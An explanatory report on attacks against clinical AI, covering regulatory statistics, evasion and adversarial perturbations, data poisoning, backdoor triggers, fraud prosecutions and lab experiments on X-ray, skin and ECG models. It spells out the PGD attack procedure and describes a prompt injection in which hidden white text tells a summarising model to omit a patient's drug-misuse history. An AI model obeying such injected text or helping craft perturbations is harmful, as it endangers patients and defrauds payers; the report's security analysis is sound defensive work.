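# Attacks on clinical AI and what they show about security assurance

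## Clinical AI in use and how it can be attacked

Clinical AI is software that uses machine learning to inform diagnosis, treatment, triage, clinical notes or insurance coverage decisions. Developers supply many examples, such as chest X-rays that radiologists have labelled, instead of writing decision rules by hand. An algorithm then adjusts millions of numbers inside the model, called weights, until the model's outputs closely match the labels. The resulting model can be very accurate, but nobody can tell from its weights why one X-ray scored high for pneumonia and another scored low.

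Most clinical AI now in use falls into two groups. The first is diagnostic devices, mostly for analysing medical images, which regulators authorise before they go on sale. The second is tools that use large language models to draft clinical notes, summarise records and answer patients' questions. Many of these tools have come into use without being reviewed as medical devices.

### Authorised diagnostic devices

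The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorises medical devices, including software that analyses medical images, and publishes a list of those that use AI. The list had 1,614 entries in September 2026, up from 1,451 a year earlier, according to *The Current State Of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (Mesko, 2026). Radiology accounts for 1,230 of the entries and cardiology, the next largest field, for 154. The true number of authorised devices that use AI is probably higher, because the FDA compiles the list mainly by looking for AI-related terms in the public summaries of its decisions, and warns that it is not comprehensive.

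Of the 1,614 devices, 1,553 came through the 510(k) route, in which the manufacturer shows that a new device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. Mesko notes that this route does not require a new clinical trial. Only 21 devices went through premarket approval, the strictest route, which requires clinical evidence of safety and effectiveness.

Few of these devices are linked to a patient trial. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (Lunde, 2026) searched trial registries and publications for every AI device authorised up to early December 2025. Of the 1,357 devices, 34 were linked to a registered prospective trial, which enrols patients and follows them forward, and three had evidence on outcomes such as death, illness or readmission to hospital. The share with a registered trial is lowest in radiology, at 3 of 1,059 devices, according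 to AuntMinnie's *Most FDA-cleared AI medical devices not tested on patient outcomes*. The missing trials do not prove that the devices work badly, because manufacturers submit test data that the public never sees. But outsiders have little evidence on how the devices affect ordinary patients, and that is easier to establish than how the devices perform when someone tries to fool them.

### Language-model tools

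The most common hospital product of this kind is the note-taking assistant, which records the conversation between doctor and patient and drafts a clinical note for the doctor to check. *Ambient AI Tool Adoption in US Hospitals and Associated Factors* (2026) covered the 2,784 American hospitals that use Epic, the country's largest vendor of electronic health records, and counted 1,744 (62.6%) as adopters in June 2025. A hospital counted as an adopter if its parent health system had installed a tool or was still installing one, so actual use may have been lower.

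Doctors use language models for many other tasks. In an American Medical Association survey of nearly 1,700 physicians, 28% used AI to summarise patients' charts, 19% to draft replies to patients' messages and 17% to assist with diagnosis (O'Reilly, 2026, *More than 80% of physicians use AI professionally*). Patients also use chatbots directly. In a May 2026 poll by the health policy organisation KFF (2026), 29% of American adults said they used AI tools for health information at least monthly, up from 17% two years earlier.

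Some hospitals now run agents, language-model systems that can take actions such as looking up a record or starting a workflow. *Health care's emerging risk* (Bettelheim, 2026) cites a survey of 250 health security and AI officials in which 28% of organisations had agents in production and another 44% were testing them. The survey was done for Imprivata, which sells security products to hospitals, so the figures are best treated as rough estimates.

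Whether such a tool counts as a medical device depends largely on what its maker intends it to do. *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), from the law firm Cooley, explains that a 2016 law took some decision-support software out of the legal definition of a device, but not software that analyses medical images. According to *FDA Clinical Decision Support Software Guidance Refresh*, from the law firm Katten, software is now likely to fall outside device regulation if it works from ordinary clinical information, offers a clinician options and makes its reasoning clear enough to check. Decision support aimed at patients is generally regulated as a device, according to the training provider CITI Program. MedTech Dive reports that general-purpose chatbots are outside the FDA's remit, even though many people ask them medical questions.

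By September 2026 the FDA had not authorised any device that uses generative AI. It published a discussion paper on the subject in August, which received hundreds of comments, according to *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026). The line between the two groups may soon blur, since the agency has given "breakthrough" status to products that both interpret chest X-rays and draft the radiologist's report.

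### The path of a chest X-ray

Suppose a doctor orders a chest X-ray for a patient with a bad cough, at a hospital that uses software to mark suspected abnormalities. The FDA cleared one such product, DeepHealth's Chest XRay, in September 2026 (Imaging Technology News, *FDA Clears Chest X-ray Solution from DeepHealth*, 2026). The steps below are typical of hospitals in general, not specific to that product.

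The X-ray machine's detector produces a grid of numbers, one brightness value for each pixel. Software in the machine sharpens the picture, attaches a header with the patient's name and the machine's settings, and saves everything in DICOM, the standard format for medical images. An attacker at this point may need no technical skill. A dishonest clinic can image a sicker person under the patient's name. Someone with access to the machine's workstation can edit the file before it leaves the room.

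The file then crosses the hospital network to the image archive. Hospitals have often left this traffic unencrypted, so an intruder on the network, or an employee with a login to the archive, may be able to change the pixels or the header.

The archive forwards a copy to the model, which runs on a hospital server or in the vendor's cloud. The model computes a score for each possible finding, and if the score for a collapsed lung passes the manufacturer's threshold, the software draws a box around the suspicious area. Some products also move the patient up the radiologist's queue. At this stage an attacker can carry out an *evasion attack*, which alters the input to a finished model without changing the model. Suppose the patient has a collapsed lung, the threshold is 0.5, and the unaltered image would score 0.9. The attacker changes the brightness of many pixels by amounts too small for a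 person to see, the score drops to 0.2, and no box appears. Researchers call the change a *perturbation* and the altered image an *adversarial example*. If the attacker reaches only the forwarded copy, the radiologist still sees the original from the archive, and no one knows that the model scored a different image.

Evasion attacks also work on data other than images. *Systematically Assessing the Security Risks of AI/ML-enabled Connected Healthcare Systems* (Elnawawy, Hallajiyan and colleagues, 2024) works through an attack on a system that predicts blood glucose and recommends insulin doses. The patient's glucose meter sends its readings to a phone app over Bluetooth, and an attacker who exploits a known Bluetooth weakness can change the readings on the way. The system then recommends the wrong dose, even if the cloud server and insulin pump are secure. The researchers used a publicly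 described prediction model because the maker of the commercial app they had in mind does not disclose its own.

In the X-ray department, the radiologist looks at the image and any boxes, then writes a report. A radiologist who spots the collapsed lung despite the attack has at least partly defeated it. But a false low score can still harm an urgent patient by leaving them at the back of the queue.

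After that, a coder or a coding program turns the report into diagnosis and procedure codes, which the hospital sends to the insurer as a claim. The insurer may run its own software on the claim and any attached images. At this last step, the attacker can be the healthcare provider, which has lawful access to every file it sends and may be paid more for some findings than for others.

The report also stays in the patient's record, where a language model may process it months later. Such a model reads its developer's instructions and the documents it summarises as one stream of text, and cannot always tell them apart. *Prompt injection* exploits this weakness with text or image content that the model wrongly treats as an instruction. A patient who wants opioids might bring a letter from another clinic that contains an instruction, in white type on the white page, to leave the history of drug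 misuse out of any summary. The doctor would see an ordinary letter and then a summary that omits this history. The damage can spread further with an agent. Bettelheim describes experts' concern that an outsider could inject prompts into a physician's bot and have it look up sensitive information and move across clinical systems.

### The path of a model

Well before the patient's visit, the detection software's developer collects chest X-rays, often hundreds of thousands, from partner hospitals and public datasets. Every image needs a label, and since radiologists' time is expensive, developers often use software to extract the labels from old reports.

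Anyone who can add files or change labels at this stage can carry out *data poisoning*, which means planting false or altered examples in the data a model learns from. For instance, an employee at one contributing hospital could change the labels on some X-rays of small lung tumours to "normal". If the employee changes a large enough share, the finished model will miss more small tumours at every hospital that buys it.

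Elnawawy and colleagues took 20 FDA-authorised devices from 13 medical fields and looked for published attacks on the type of algorithm each one uses. Most of the algorithms were open to attack during use, but only a few were open to attack through training (poisoning), which also takes more false inputs. The devices open to poisoning were mostly in hospitals and diagnostic centres, where the same sensors collect data from many patients. An attacker who controlled those sensors for long enough could contaminate a training set and so affect many people. The researchers did not attack the 20 products, and for some of them had to guess the algorithm from the task. They present a match between an algorithm and a published attack as a potential risk, not as proof that a given product is vulnerable.

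In the next stage, training, developers often adapt a model that somebody else has already trained on general images. Either the training data or the borrowed model can introduce a *backdoor*, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger the attacker has chosen. For example, an attacker might add X-rays with a small bright square in one corner to the training set, all labelled normal whatever the lungs look like. The finished model would then handle ordinary X-rays correctly but return "normal" for any image with the square.

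The developer tests the trained model on images held back from training. Crude poisoning may show up as lower accuracy, but the backdoor will go unnoticed unless some of the test images happen to carry the trigger. The manufacturer then obtains clearance and installs the software. An intruder who copies the weights from a hospital server can study the model for as long as they like. Later the manufacturer retrains the model on newer images, some of which may come from its own customers, and ships an update. Each update gives an attacker another chance to get at the data, the training process or the file that delivers the new version.

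### What the attacker knows

How seriously to take any of these attacks depends on who might carry them out. A *threat model* is a description of who the attacker is, what they want, what they know and what they can change. In one, the attacker is a clinic owner who profits from positive findings and can edit the clinic's own images, but doesn't know how the insurer's software works internally. In another, it is a criminal with stolen model weights and a login to the archive. A defence that stops the clinic owner may not stop the criminal.

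In a *white-box attack* the attacker has full knowledge of the model. Let f(x) be the model's score for a disease, where x is the list of pixel values. To hide the disease, the attacker looks for a perturbation δ that makes f(x + δ) as low as possible while changing no pixel by more than a small amount ε. Because the attacker knows the model's weights, they can use a standard calculation to find the slope of the score with respect to every pixel at once. They then change each pixel by up to ε in the direction that lowers the score, usually in several smaller steps, recalculating the slope at each one.

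An attacker without access to the model's internals has to mount a *black-box attack*. One way is to submit an image, look at the output, alter the image a little and submit it again. This can take thousands of attempts, and more if the system returns only a yes or no. An alert operator may notice the traffic.

A *transfer attack* gets around that problem by building the adversarial example on a substitute model and then using it on the real target. For chest X-rays, the substitute could be a model the attacker trained at home on public images. Transfer attacks are less dependable than white-box attacks, but they often work because models that learn the same task from similar data tend to rely on similar patterns. They should be easier when the substitute and the target are built on the same model. MedTech Dive notes that some makers of generative devices may build on existing third-party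 models, and if such a model is public, an attacker can download it and use it as the substitute.

### Accident and attack

Clinical AI can also fail without an attacker. For example, a hospital might buy a new scanner whose software sharpens edges more than the old one did, and a model trained on the old images might begin to flag healthy lungs. A model can also fail when patients differ from those in the studies. A co-author of Lunde's study told AuntMinnie that existing trials of AI devices almost universally excluded children and often left out people who do not speak English.

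Failures of this kind can be serious, but nobody causes them on purpose. They tend to affect many patients in a similar way, so a hospital that monitors its results has a fair chance of noticing them. An attacker chooses the patient and the direction of the error, and can try something else once the hospital has fixed the problem. The same flaw can lead to both accidental failures and attacks. Suppose a model has come to associate the mark that portable X-ray machines leave on images with severe illness, because the sickest patients are X-rayed in bed. Its accuracy will drop when the hospital changes its machines, and a fraudster can paste the mark onto a healthy patient's image to make the patient appear severely ill to the model.

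A deliberate change to an image can move a model's score much further than random noise of the same size. Suppose the score is a weighted sum of n pixels, with weights of equal size w, some positive and some negative. If random noise moves each pixel up or down by ε, the effects mostly cancel out, and the score typically changes by about √n × w × ε. An attacker who knows the signs of the weights can move every pixel in the harmful direction, which changes the score by n × w × ε. In an image 1,000 pixels square, n is a million, so the attacker's change moves the score 1,000 times as far as typical noise of the same size per pixel. Real models are more complicated, but for small changes many behave enough like a weighted sum that deliberate changes still have a much larger effect than noise. A developer could therefore test with noisy images for years without finding the harmful pattern.

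Conventional safety testing samples ordinary cases. If a developer runs 3,000 representative X-rays of diseased lungs through a model and it misses none, the developer can be 95% confident that the miss rate on similar images is below about 1 in 1,000. That figure holds as long as new images resemble the sample and arrive in the same proportions. Security assurance has to consider an opponent who chooses the case. If the model fails on one image in 10,000, that low average doesn't protect against an opponent who can find or make such an image.

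Elnawawy and colleagues say that manufacturers typically prioritize accuracy and failures that don't involve an attacker. They also argue that testing each device separately can miss dangerous combinations of flaws. For example, an attacker who can alter glucose readings can craft false ones that are more likely to work if they can also see the commands sent to the insulin pump. On its own, being able to see those commands looks like a minor privacy flaw. An assurance case, the structured argument that a system is acceptably safe or secure for a stated use, would have to cover the meter, the Bluetooth link, the phone and the pump as well as the model.

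## What fraud cases and billing records show about motives

The most obvious motive for attacking clinical AI in American health care is money. Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial attacks on medical machine learning*, argued that so much money depends on medical software that health care is a plausible place for adversarial examples to move from the lab into real use. Court records and billing data now allow a partial test of that argument.

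### The argument from incentives

Providers want to maximise the payment on each insurance claim, and insurers want to minimise it. Insurers receive billions of claims a year, so they screen them with automated fraud detectors, which increasingly use machine learning.

Many providers already shape the input to this software by *upcoding*, which means billing for a more expensive service than the one the patient received, such as charging a routine visit as a complex one. Finlayson and colleagues called the practice rampant and put medical fraud as a whole at $250 billion. They acknowledged that nobody had yet found a sophisticated adversarial attack in health care, but argued that the incentives for one may already exist. A billing department that now guesses which codes will be accepted could instead have a program search for the combination that pays most without setting off the fraud detector.

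In one of their examples, an insurer pays for removing a mole only if its software classifies a photograph of the mole as melanoma. A dishonest clinic first submits photographs of other patients' moles. The insurer responds with audits or technical checks that each photograph shows the right patient. The clinic then photographs the right patient's harmless mole and adds a perturbation too small to see, which makes the software classify the mole as malignant. The same group had already produced such an image in experiments in 2018. A human reviewer might not catch the fraud, because experts often cannot say for certain whether a borderline mole is cancerous, and a careful fraudster would submit only borderline cases.

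The second example involves the risk scores that some insurers use to decide whether to refuse an opioid prescription. Finlayson and colleagues imagine a doctor who is certain that her patient needs the drug but expects the software to reject the prescription, so she enters phrases or billing codes that she knows will lower the score. In their illustration, changing "back pain" to "lumbago" and "alcohol abuse" to "alcohol dependence" lowers the predicted risk from high to low, though a colleague would learn much the same from either version of the note.

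In the third example, a drug company runs a trial in which software measures the result by comparing images of each patient before and after treatment. The company adds a perturbation to the "after" images to get the improvement it wants. Finlayson and colleagues suggest that some companies would do this for profit, and others to rescue a borderline result for a product that might save lives. The scheme would work only if regulators accepted such measurements, which the FDA had expressed interest in doing.

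### What prosecutors have documented

The closest real parallel to the mole example is the case of Scott Charmoli, a Wisconsin dentist. He persuaded patients that they needed crowns, broke their teeth with his drill, and sent insurers X-rays of the damage as proof, according to the Department of Justice's *Federal Jury Finds Grafton Dentist Guilty of Healthcare Fraud and False Statements* (2022). The insurers assumed that the X-rays showed the teeth before treatment, and paid. He billed more than $4.2 million for crowns between 2016 and 2019. He was sentenced to 54 months in prison, according to the department's *Grafton Dentist Sentenced to 54 Months' Imprisonment* (2022). The X-rays were unaltered pictures of the right patients' teeth, so they would have passed the checks in the second round of the mole example, even though Charmoli had damaged the teeth before taking them.

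*National Health Care Fraud Takedown Results in 455 Defendants Charged* (Department of Labor Office of Inspector General, 2026) describes a more recent case, in which a hospice owner allegedly tried to fool a statistical screen. Prosecutors in California allege that he enrolled patients who were not dying and billed Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for older people, for their care. Medicare treats a high share of patients leaving a hospice alive as a sign of fraud. To lower his share, the owner allegedly paid a funeral home employee $1,000 to $3,000 a person for the details of people who had recently died, then billed for a few days of care for each and forged the records.

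If a hypothetical hospice has 100 patients and 60 leave alive, adding 50 people who have already died would lower its live-discharge rate from 60% to 40%, for between $50,000 and $150,000 in bribes. This has the form of an evasion attack, but the screen may have only ranked hospices by one percentage, and the charges have not yet been proved.

Practice Fusion, which sold electronic health records software, changed the tool itself. The software showed doctors alerts with treatment advice. The company admitted that it had asked an opioid maker for nearly $1 million to create an alert about pain that would lead doctors to prescribe more extended-release opioids. The opioid maker's marketing department supplied the money and helped design the alert. Practice Fusion promoted the deal as a good return on investment. In January 2020 it agreed to pay $145 million to settle criminal and civil investigations,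 as the Department of Justice announced in *Electronic Health Records Vendor to Pay $145 Million*. The settlement identified the opioid maker only as "Pharma Co. X", according to Covington's *Electronic Health Record Company Settles Department of Justice Kickback Probe* (2020).

The civil settlement also covered thirteen other sponsored alerts. Prosecutors alleged that drug companies had chosen the guidelines behind some alerts, set the criteria for showing them and drafted the wording. Practice Fusion did not admit to these allegations. It is also unclear how much the alerts changed prescribing. The Department of Justice reported that doctors wrote "numerous prescriptions" after seeing them, but some of those doctors would have prescribed the same drugs anyway.

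Practice Fusion's alerts seem to have used fixed criteria rather than machine learning. The case is still relevant to assuring clinical AI systems because the supplier itself was corrupt. A tester might have found no way for an outsider to tamper with the pain alert, and the alert would still have served the opioid maker.

Insurers also have a financial motive to make patients look sicker, because under Medicare Advantage the government pays private insurers more to cover sicker Medicare patients. Affiliates of Kaiser Permanente, which both insures and treats patients, agreed in January 2026 to pay $556 million over allegations that they had submitted invalid diagnosis codes to raise these payments, according to the HHS Office of Inspector General's *Kaiser Permanente Affiliates Pay $556 Million to Resolve False Claims Act Allegations* (2026). The government alleged that Kaiser had pressed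 doctors to alter records after patients' visits between 2009 and 2018. Two former employees who raised the allegations will share $95 million, according to Bloomberg Law's *Kaiser Affiliates Agree to $556 Million False Claims Settlement* (2026).

The national figures are large, but they measure what prosecutors pursue, which may be quite different from the amount of fraud. In June 2026 the government announced charges against 455 people over more than $6.5 billion in false claims. A year earlier it had charged 324 people over $14.6 billion, according to CMS's *National Health Care Fraud Takedown Results in 324 Defendants Charged* (2025). One scheme made up $10.6 billion of the 2025 total, so the drop does not mean that fraud fell by half. The Department of Justice's *False Claims Act Settlements and Judgments Exceed $6.8B in Fiscal Year 2025* reports that civil settlements and judgments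 under the False Claims Act, the main law against defrauding the government, reached a record $6.8 billion in the year to September 2025, with more than $5.7 billion of that from health care. Some of that money may never be collected. The Anti-Fraud Coalition's *Fiscal Year 2025 Numbers at a Glance* (2026) notes that the total includes judgments under appeal, including one for $1.6 billion.

### AI and the rise in billing codes

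Since 2019, providers have acquired their own AI. Note-taking assistants put more of each consultation into the record, and coding software then scans it for diagnoses that the hospital can bill. Insurers usually pay a hospital a fixed sum per admission, set by the type of case, and pay more if the patient had complications. One extra diagnosis can therefore raise the payment even if the care stays the same.

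*Rising Coding Intensity and Its Impact on Health Care Affordability* (Wennberg, Fressin and colleagues, 2026) looked for this pattern in claims sent to Blue Cross and Blue Shield insurers between April 2022 and March 2025. It singled out anaemia from blood loss after childbirth, which doctors often treat with a transfusion. At hospitals where use of the code had grown by 30% or more, the share of maternity admissions with the diagnosis rose from 4.0% to 12.3%, while the share with a transfusion rose from 0.8% to 1.2%. One insurer then audited maternity cases at a hospital system among the country's biggest outliers and found that fewer than 20% met the clinical criteria for the diagnosis.

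The audit is good evidence that many of that system's codes were wrong, but it covers only that system, which the insurer audited because its figures were extreme. The fast-growing hospitals also started well below the 7.9% rate at the other hospitals, so part of their rise may be catching up. The study comes from the insurers' side, and its link to AI is based only on timing. The researchers did not compare hospitals with and without the tools, and they did not judge intent.

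A second study, Trilliant Health's *Increased Outpatient Coding Intensity Following Hospital Adoption of AI-Enabled Scribing*, found a similar trend at six large health systems that had announced they were using AI note-taking. Between 2018 and 2024, the share of new-patient visits billed at the two highest levels rose by 12 to 20 percentage points. The analysts offer a more charitable explanation, which is that better notes probably caused the rise because doctors used to bill for less work than they had done. The study had no comparison group, the rules for choosing a billing level changed in 2021, and much of the period came before the tools were common.

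Trilliant's analysts consider fraud unlikely because it would take a conspiracy among software makers, or among doctors in unrelated systems. This is not very convincing, because a product tuned to find the best-paid codes could push up billing at every hospital that bought it without any conspiracy. The analysts also argue that an insurer could check any claim against the digital record the tools leave. But the GAO, the US Congress's audit office, has noted that some tools may not store recordings or transcripts, which limits independent checks.

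At UCSF, a university health system in San Francisco, doctors who adopted AI note-taking saw 0.80 more patients a week than those who did not, and insurers did not deny their claims more often. The study's lead author said it was still unclear how much of the gains came from extra care and how much from changes in coding. Axios reported in April 2026 that insurers and providers in a joint working group agreed that coding had become more intensive, especially in 2025, but that good data for that year did not yet exist.

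Insurers have responded with automation. In October 2025, Cigna began automatically cutting many mid- and high-level visit claims by one level unless the documentation clearly supports the higher code, according to Digital Health Insights. The American Hospital Association's *Fact Sheet* (2026) calls insurers' allegations of upcoding unsubstantiated and criticises such programmes for reducing payment without anyone reviewing the medical records. Dai, Kvedar and Polsky's *Policy brief* (2025) calls the exchange a "coding arms race".

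This is fairly close to what Finlayson and colleagues predicted. Software already does the search they imagined, mostly lawfully, by looking for the best-paid codes a record will support. But their prediction also included evasion, and none of these studies found a tool that anyone had tuned to evade a particular insurer's fraud detector.

### Who might attack

Motives and access differ across these cases. The table lists seven possible attackers, and its entries for skill are rough judgements.

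| Attacker | Possible gain | Access | Skill needed | Closest documented conduct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provider | Higher payments, or approval for a treatment | Takes the images, writes the notes, submits the claims | Low for upcoding or staged images; high for invisible perturbations | Charmoli's X-rays of teeth he had broken (Department of Justice) |
| Insurer | Lower payouts, or higher government payments for sicker members | Runs the claims software and can influence affiliated doctors | Low | Kaiser settlement over invalid codes (HHS Office of Inspector General) |
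| Manufacturer | More sales of a drug, device or program | Builds the tool or pays those who do | Low, since it can change the tool directly | Practice Fusion's pain alert (Department of Justice) |
| Trial sponsor | Approval of a product | Handles trial data before the software reads it | Low for swapping files; high for perturbations | None here; a hypothetical example in Finlayson and colleagues |
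| Patient seeking drugs | A prescription | Describes the symptoms and brings in outside documents | Low for a false history or hidden text | None here |
| Extortionist | A ransom for restoring or not corrupting results | None at first; must break in or buy a login | Moderate to high | None here involving AI |
| Insider | Drugs, bribes or revenge | Has a working login and physical access | Low | Medical staff charged with stealing patients' fentanyl and hydrocodone (CMS) |

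Only the extortionist has to break in. The other six can do at least some damage with the access they already have through their work or treatment. Passwords and encryption would do little to stop them, and an assurance case that assumed the attacker was an outside hacker would miss most of the people in these records.

### Attacks and workarounds

Calling a changed input an "attack" assumes that the software was right. In *Workarounds and Medical Machine Learning* (2019), the writer Tom Slee objected that much of what Finlayson and colleagues describe could equally be a *workaround*, an input that somebody changes on purpose to correct a model's mistake. If the opioid score is wrong about the patient, a doctor who rewords her note to change the score is correcting an error.

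Researchers can easily tell an attack from a workaround in a laboratory, because they know the correct answer for every image. In a clinic, often nobody knows the correct answer, as Finlayson and colleagues say of moles. Slee argues that machine learning then has no technical way to distinguish the two, since both are deliberate changes to an input to get a desired output. He mentions that some researchers call any attempt to influence a model an attack, which would include polishing a CV that a model will screen.

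Slee also thinks the *Science* article takes the insurer's side. It treats the provider as the likely attacker and gives little attention to insurers who refuse valid claims knowing that many patients and doctors will not appeal. One of its proposals is to store a digital fingerprint of each image when it is captured, so that investigators can detect later changes. Slee worries that such controls would stop honest workarounds along with fraud, and leave doctors with less room for judgement and no way to push back.

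Finlayson and colleagues recognised this. They write of a "moral gray zone", and their main example comes from billing. The Endocrine Society, a professional body for hormone specialists, advised doctors not to bill for metabolic syndrome in patients with obesity, because insurers were likely to refuse that combination, and to bill instead for the component conditions, such as high blood pressure. Every code on the claim would be true, but the doctor would leave out another true one. They place photographing a mole from a favourable angle in the same zone, since a dermatologist could hold the camera at any angle.

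Slee is right that the software cannot detect the difference, but other evidence sometimes reveals it. Charmoli drilled teeth that had been sound, and a funeral home's records would show whether the hospice's extra patients were already dead. Asking whether the provider gave the insurer false information would sort many cases correctly, including most that reach court. It would not settle cases involving the choice of camera angle or the choice between "back pain" and "lumbago".

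The doctor's good intentions also matter less in a security assessment than in ethics. If certain phrases get opioids approved for a patient in pain, the same phrases will work for a clinic that sells prescriptions to dealers. The June 2026 charges included 28 licensed medical professionals accused of diverting opioids and other controlled drugs, according to the Department of Labor Office of Inspector General. An insurer that closed the loophole without fixing the faulty score would stop this misuse but leave the honest doctor's patient without treatment.

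### Why ordinary fraud may be enough

These records show that people in health care will falsify images, records and software for money, but not that anyone has used a technical attack on a clinical model. A fraudster might not bother with one because ordinary fraud is easier. The clinic in the mole example could send a photograph of another patient's mole in a minute. To add an invisible perturbation instead, it would need the insurer's model or a good substitute, someone who can compute the change, and a way to submit the altered file without the insurer's systems compressing or resizing it.

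Many of the schemes prosecutors describe were crude. One defendant allegedly billed Illinois's Medicaid programme, which covers people on low incomes, for 500 or more hours of counselling and therapy a day, more than his staff could have delivered by working around the clock. The $10.6 billion scheme of 2025 allegedly used the stolen identities of more than a million Americans to bill for urinary catheters and other equipment. Where AI does appear, it helps people commit familiar kinds of fraud. In a $703 million case, according to CMS, the defendants allegedly used AI to forge recordings of patients agreeing to receive products, which did not require fooling a clinical model.

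The screening software may not be hard to get past either. In *Artificial intelligence in health insurance fraud detection*, Al-Ansary (2026) reviewed 33 studies of AI systems that look for fraudulent claims and found that testing on data from other health systems remained a weak point. Accuracy figures can also be misleading because fraudulent claims are rare. If one claim in 1,000 is fraudulent, a program that approves everything is 99.9% accurate.

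Court records are also a biased sample, because they include only people who got caught. Kaiser's case began with whistleblowers, and Charmoli stood out for the number of crowns he fitted. A clinic that altered a few borderline images a month might have no whistleblower and no unusual statistics. The absence of technical attacks from these records is therefore only weak evidence that none has happened. Incident reports and security tests are better places to look for them.

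The balance could shift as screening improves. In the mole example, the clinic turns to perturbations only after the insurer has blocked the easier tricks, and some of those tricks seem to be getting harder. In the catheter scheme, data analysis helped Medicare withhold all but about $41 million of the $4.45 billion it was due to pay, although private supplementary insurers still paid around $900 million. The California hospice owner allegedly responded to such monitoring by finding a funeral home employee who would take a bribe.

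## Laboratory attacks on images, signals and records

The people in the fraud cases falsified images and records by ordinary means. In the laboratory, researchers have repeatedly fooled clinical models with changes too small for a person to notice. Most of these attacks use the same calculation, whether the model analyzes chest X-rays or heart tracings.

### Why a tiny change can flip a diagnosis

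Many image models take a picture 224 pixels wide and 224 pixels high. Each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, so the model receives 150,528 numbers. Here, each number runs from 0 (dark) to 1 (bright).

Suppose again that the score for disease is a weighted sum of these numbers, with every weight either 0.001 or −0.001. An attacker who wants to hide the disease may change each number by at most 0.01, about two and a half of the 256 brightness levels in an ordinary image file. If the attacker lowers every number with a positive weight by 0.01 and raises every number with a negative weight by 0.01, each change reduces the score by 0.01 × 0.001, or 0.00001. Over 150,528 numbers, the score falls by about 1.5.

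Random changes of the same size would typically move the score by only √150,528 × 0.00001, or about 0.004.

The effect of a 1.5-point drop in the score depends on how the model turns scores into diagnoses. A common formula for the probability of disease is 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ), where s is the score. A score of 1 gives a probability of 73%. The aligned change lowers the score to −0.5 and the probability to 38%, so a model that reports disease above 50% now reports none. The random change leaves the probability within about a tenth of a percentage point of 73%. Both altered images differ from the original by exactly 0.01 in every number, and a radiologist would probably see nothing wrong with either.

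*Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems* (Finlayson, Chung and colleagues, 2019) reports that most researchers trace adversarial examples to the parts of a network that behave like a weighted sum over short distances. Real networks consist largely of such parts. *Decorrelative network architecture for robust electrocardiogram classification* attributes another explanation, a shortage of data, to early research. No training set can cover more than a tiny fraction of the possible combinations of 150,528 numbers, and training does not determine how the model behaves on the rest. The two explanations are compatible.

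### How an attacker computes the change

In a real network, the best direction for one pixel depends on the values of the others, so the attacker has to recalculate along the way. The standard method is *projected gradient descent* (PGD), which repeats one update:

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign( ∇L(xₜ, y) ) )

Here xₜ is the image after t steps and y is the correct diagnosis. L is the *loss*, a number that is small when the model gives the correct diagnosis a high probability and large when it does not. The gradient, ∇L, lists how fast the loss would rise if each of the image's 150,528 numbers rose. The sign function keeps only the direction of each slope, so every number moves by the same amount, the step size α. The projection Π pulls back any number that has moved more than ε from its original value. Developers use the same kind of calculation in training, but they change the weights instead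 of the image and lower the loss instead of raising it.

For example, suppose a pixel starts at 0.500, with ε at 0.02 and α at 0.005. If its slope stays positive, four steps take it to 0.520. A fifth would take it to 0.525, but the projection returns it to 0.520. If the slope turns negative halfway through, the pixel moves back down.

The *fast gradient sign method*, an older and usually weaker attack, takes a single step of size ε. To get a particular wrong diagnosis, the attacker replaces y with that diagnosis and subtracts the step instead of adding it.

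An *adversarial patch* is a small, undisguised picture that covers part of the image. The attacker searches for the patch that gives the desired diagnosis the highest average log-probability across many training images, positions and angles. Because of this averaging, the patch also tends to work on images the attacker has never seen. A person would notice it at once, so it suits systems where nobody looks at the image.

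All of these calculations need the model's slopes, so an attacker without them has to fall back on a transfer attack.

### The 2018 experiments

Finlayson's group tried all of this on three medical tasks in work first released in 2018. The tasks were detecting diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, a collapsed lung in chest X-rays and melanoma in photographs of moles. The group built a separate model for each, starting from ResNet-50, a widely used network already trained on everyday photographs, and training it further on public medical images. Their PGD attack took 20 steps, with ε at 0.02.

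The table gives the percentage of images that each model classified correctly.

| Images shown to the model | Retina | Chest X-ray | Skin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 91.0 | 94.9 | 87.6 |
| PGD, white-box | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| PGD, black-box (transfer) | 0.01 | 15.1 | 37.9 |
| Adversarial patch, white-box | 0.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Adversarial patch, black-box (transfer) | 3.9 | 9.7 | 1.4 |
| Ordinary patch, for comparison | 78.5 | 92.1 | 67.5 |

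The models got every image wrong under white-box PGD, with an average confidence of 100%, so a hospital could not have caught these errors by sending low-confidence cases to a doctor. Ordinary patches, taken from real images that the model had most confidently assigned to the diagnosis the attacker wanted, did much less damage than adversarial patches. Covering part of the picture therefore does not explain why the adversarial patches worked.

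The black-box results are weaker evidence about real attacks than they look, because a real attacker would rarely know so much. The substitute was another ResNet-50, and the attacker had the same training data as the target's developer. Even with this knowledge, how well the attacks transferred depended heavily on the task. The retina model failed almost completely, while the skin model was still 37.9% accurate.

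The X-ray test was also easier than clinical work. The model only had to distinguish X-rays showing a collapsed lung from those labelled "no finding", while a hospital sees many patients with other diseases. The researchers based their claim that nobody could see the PGD changes on their own inspection.

### Heart tracings

An electrocardiogram (ECG) records the heart's electrical activity as a wavy line. In *Adversarial Examples for Electrocardiograms* (2019), Han, Hu and colleagues attacked a network that reads single-lead tracings, the kind a smartwatch records. They used 8,528 public recordings, each labelled as normal rhythm, atrial fibrillation (an irregular rhythm that raises the risk of stroke), another rhythm or noise. The network had won a 2017 competition on this data and classified 88% of the test recordings correctly.

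Ordinary PGD works badly on heart tracings because it moves neighbouring points up and down in fixed steps, which leaves small square waves that no heart produces. When two specialists saw pairs of original and altered tracings, they picked out the altered one 95% of the time.

The researchers therefore limited the search to smooth changes. They set the change at each point to a weighted average of the hidden values around it, and ran PGD on those values instead of on the tracing. The smooth attack still changed the diagnosis for 74% of the tracings that the network had read correctly. The specialists now picked out the altered tracing only 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In a separate test of 250 pairs, they judged that an average of 246.5 showed the same class of rhythm before and after the attack.

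The 74% covers several kinds of error across all four classes. Medical Xpress (2020) wrongly reported it as the share of normal tracings that the system mistook for atrial fibrillation. For patients with atrial fibrillation, the researchers tried to make the system diagnose "normal", which could leave someone at risk of a stroke untreated.

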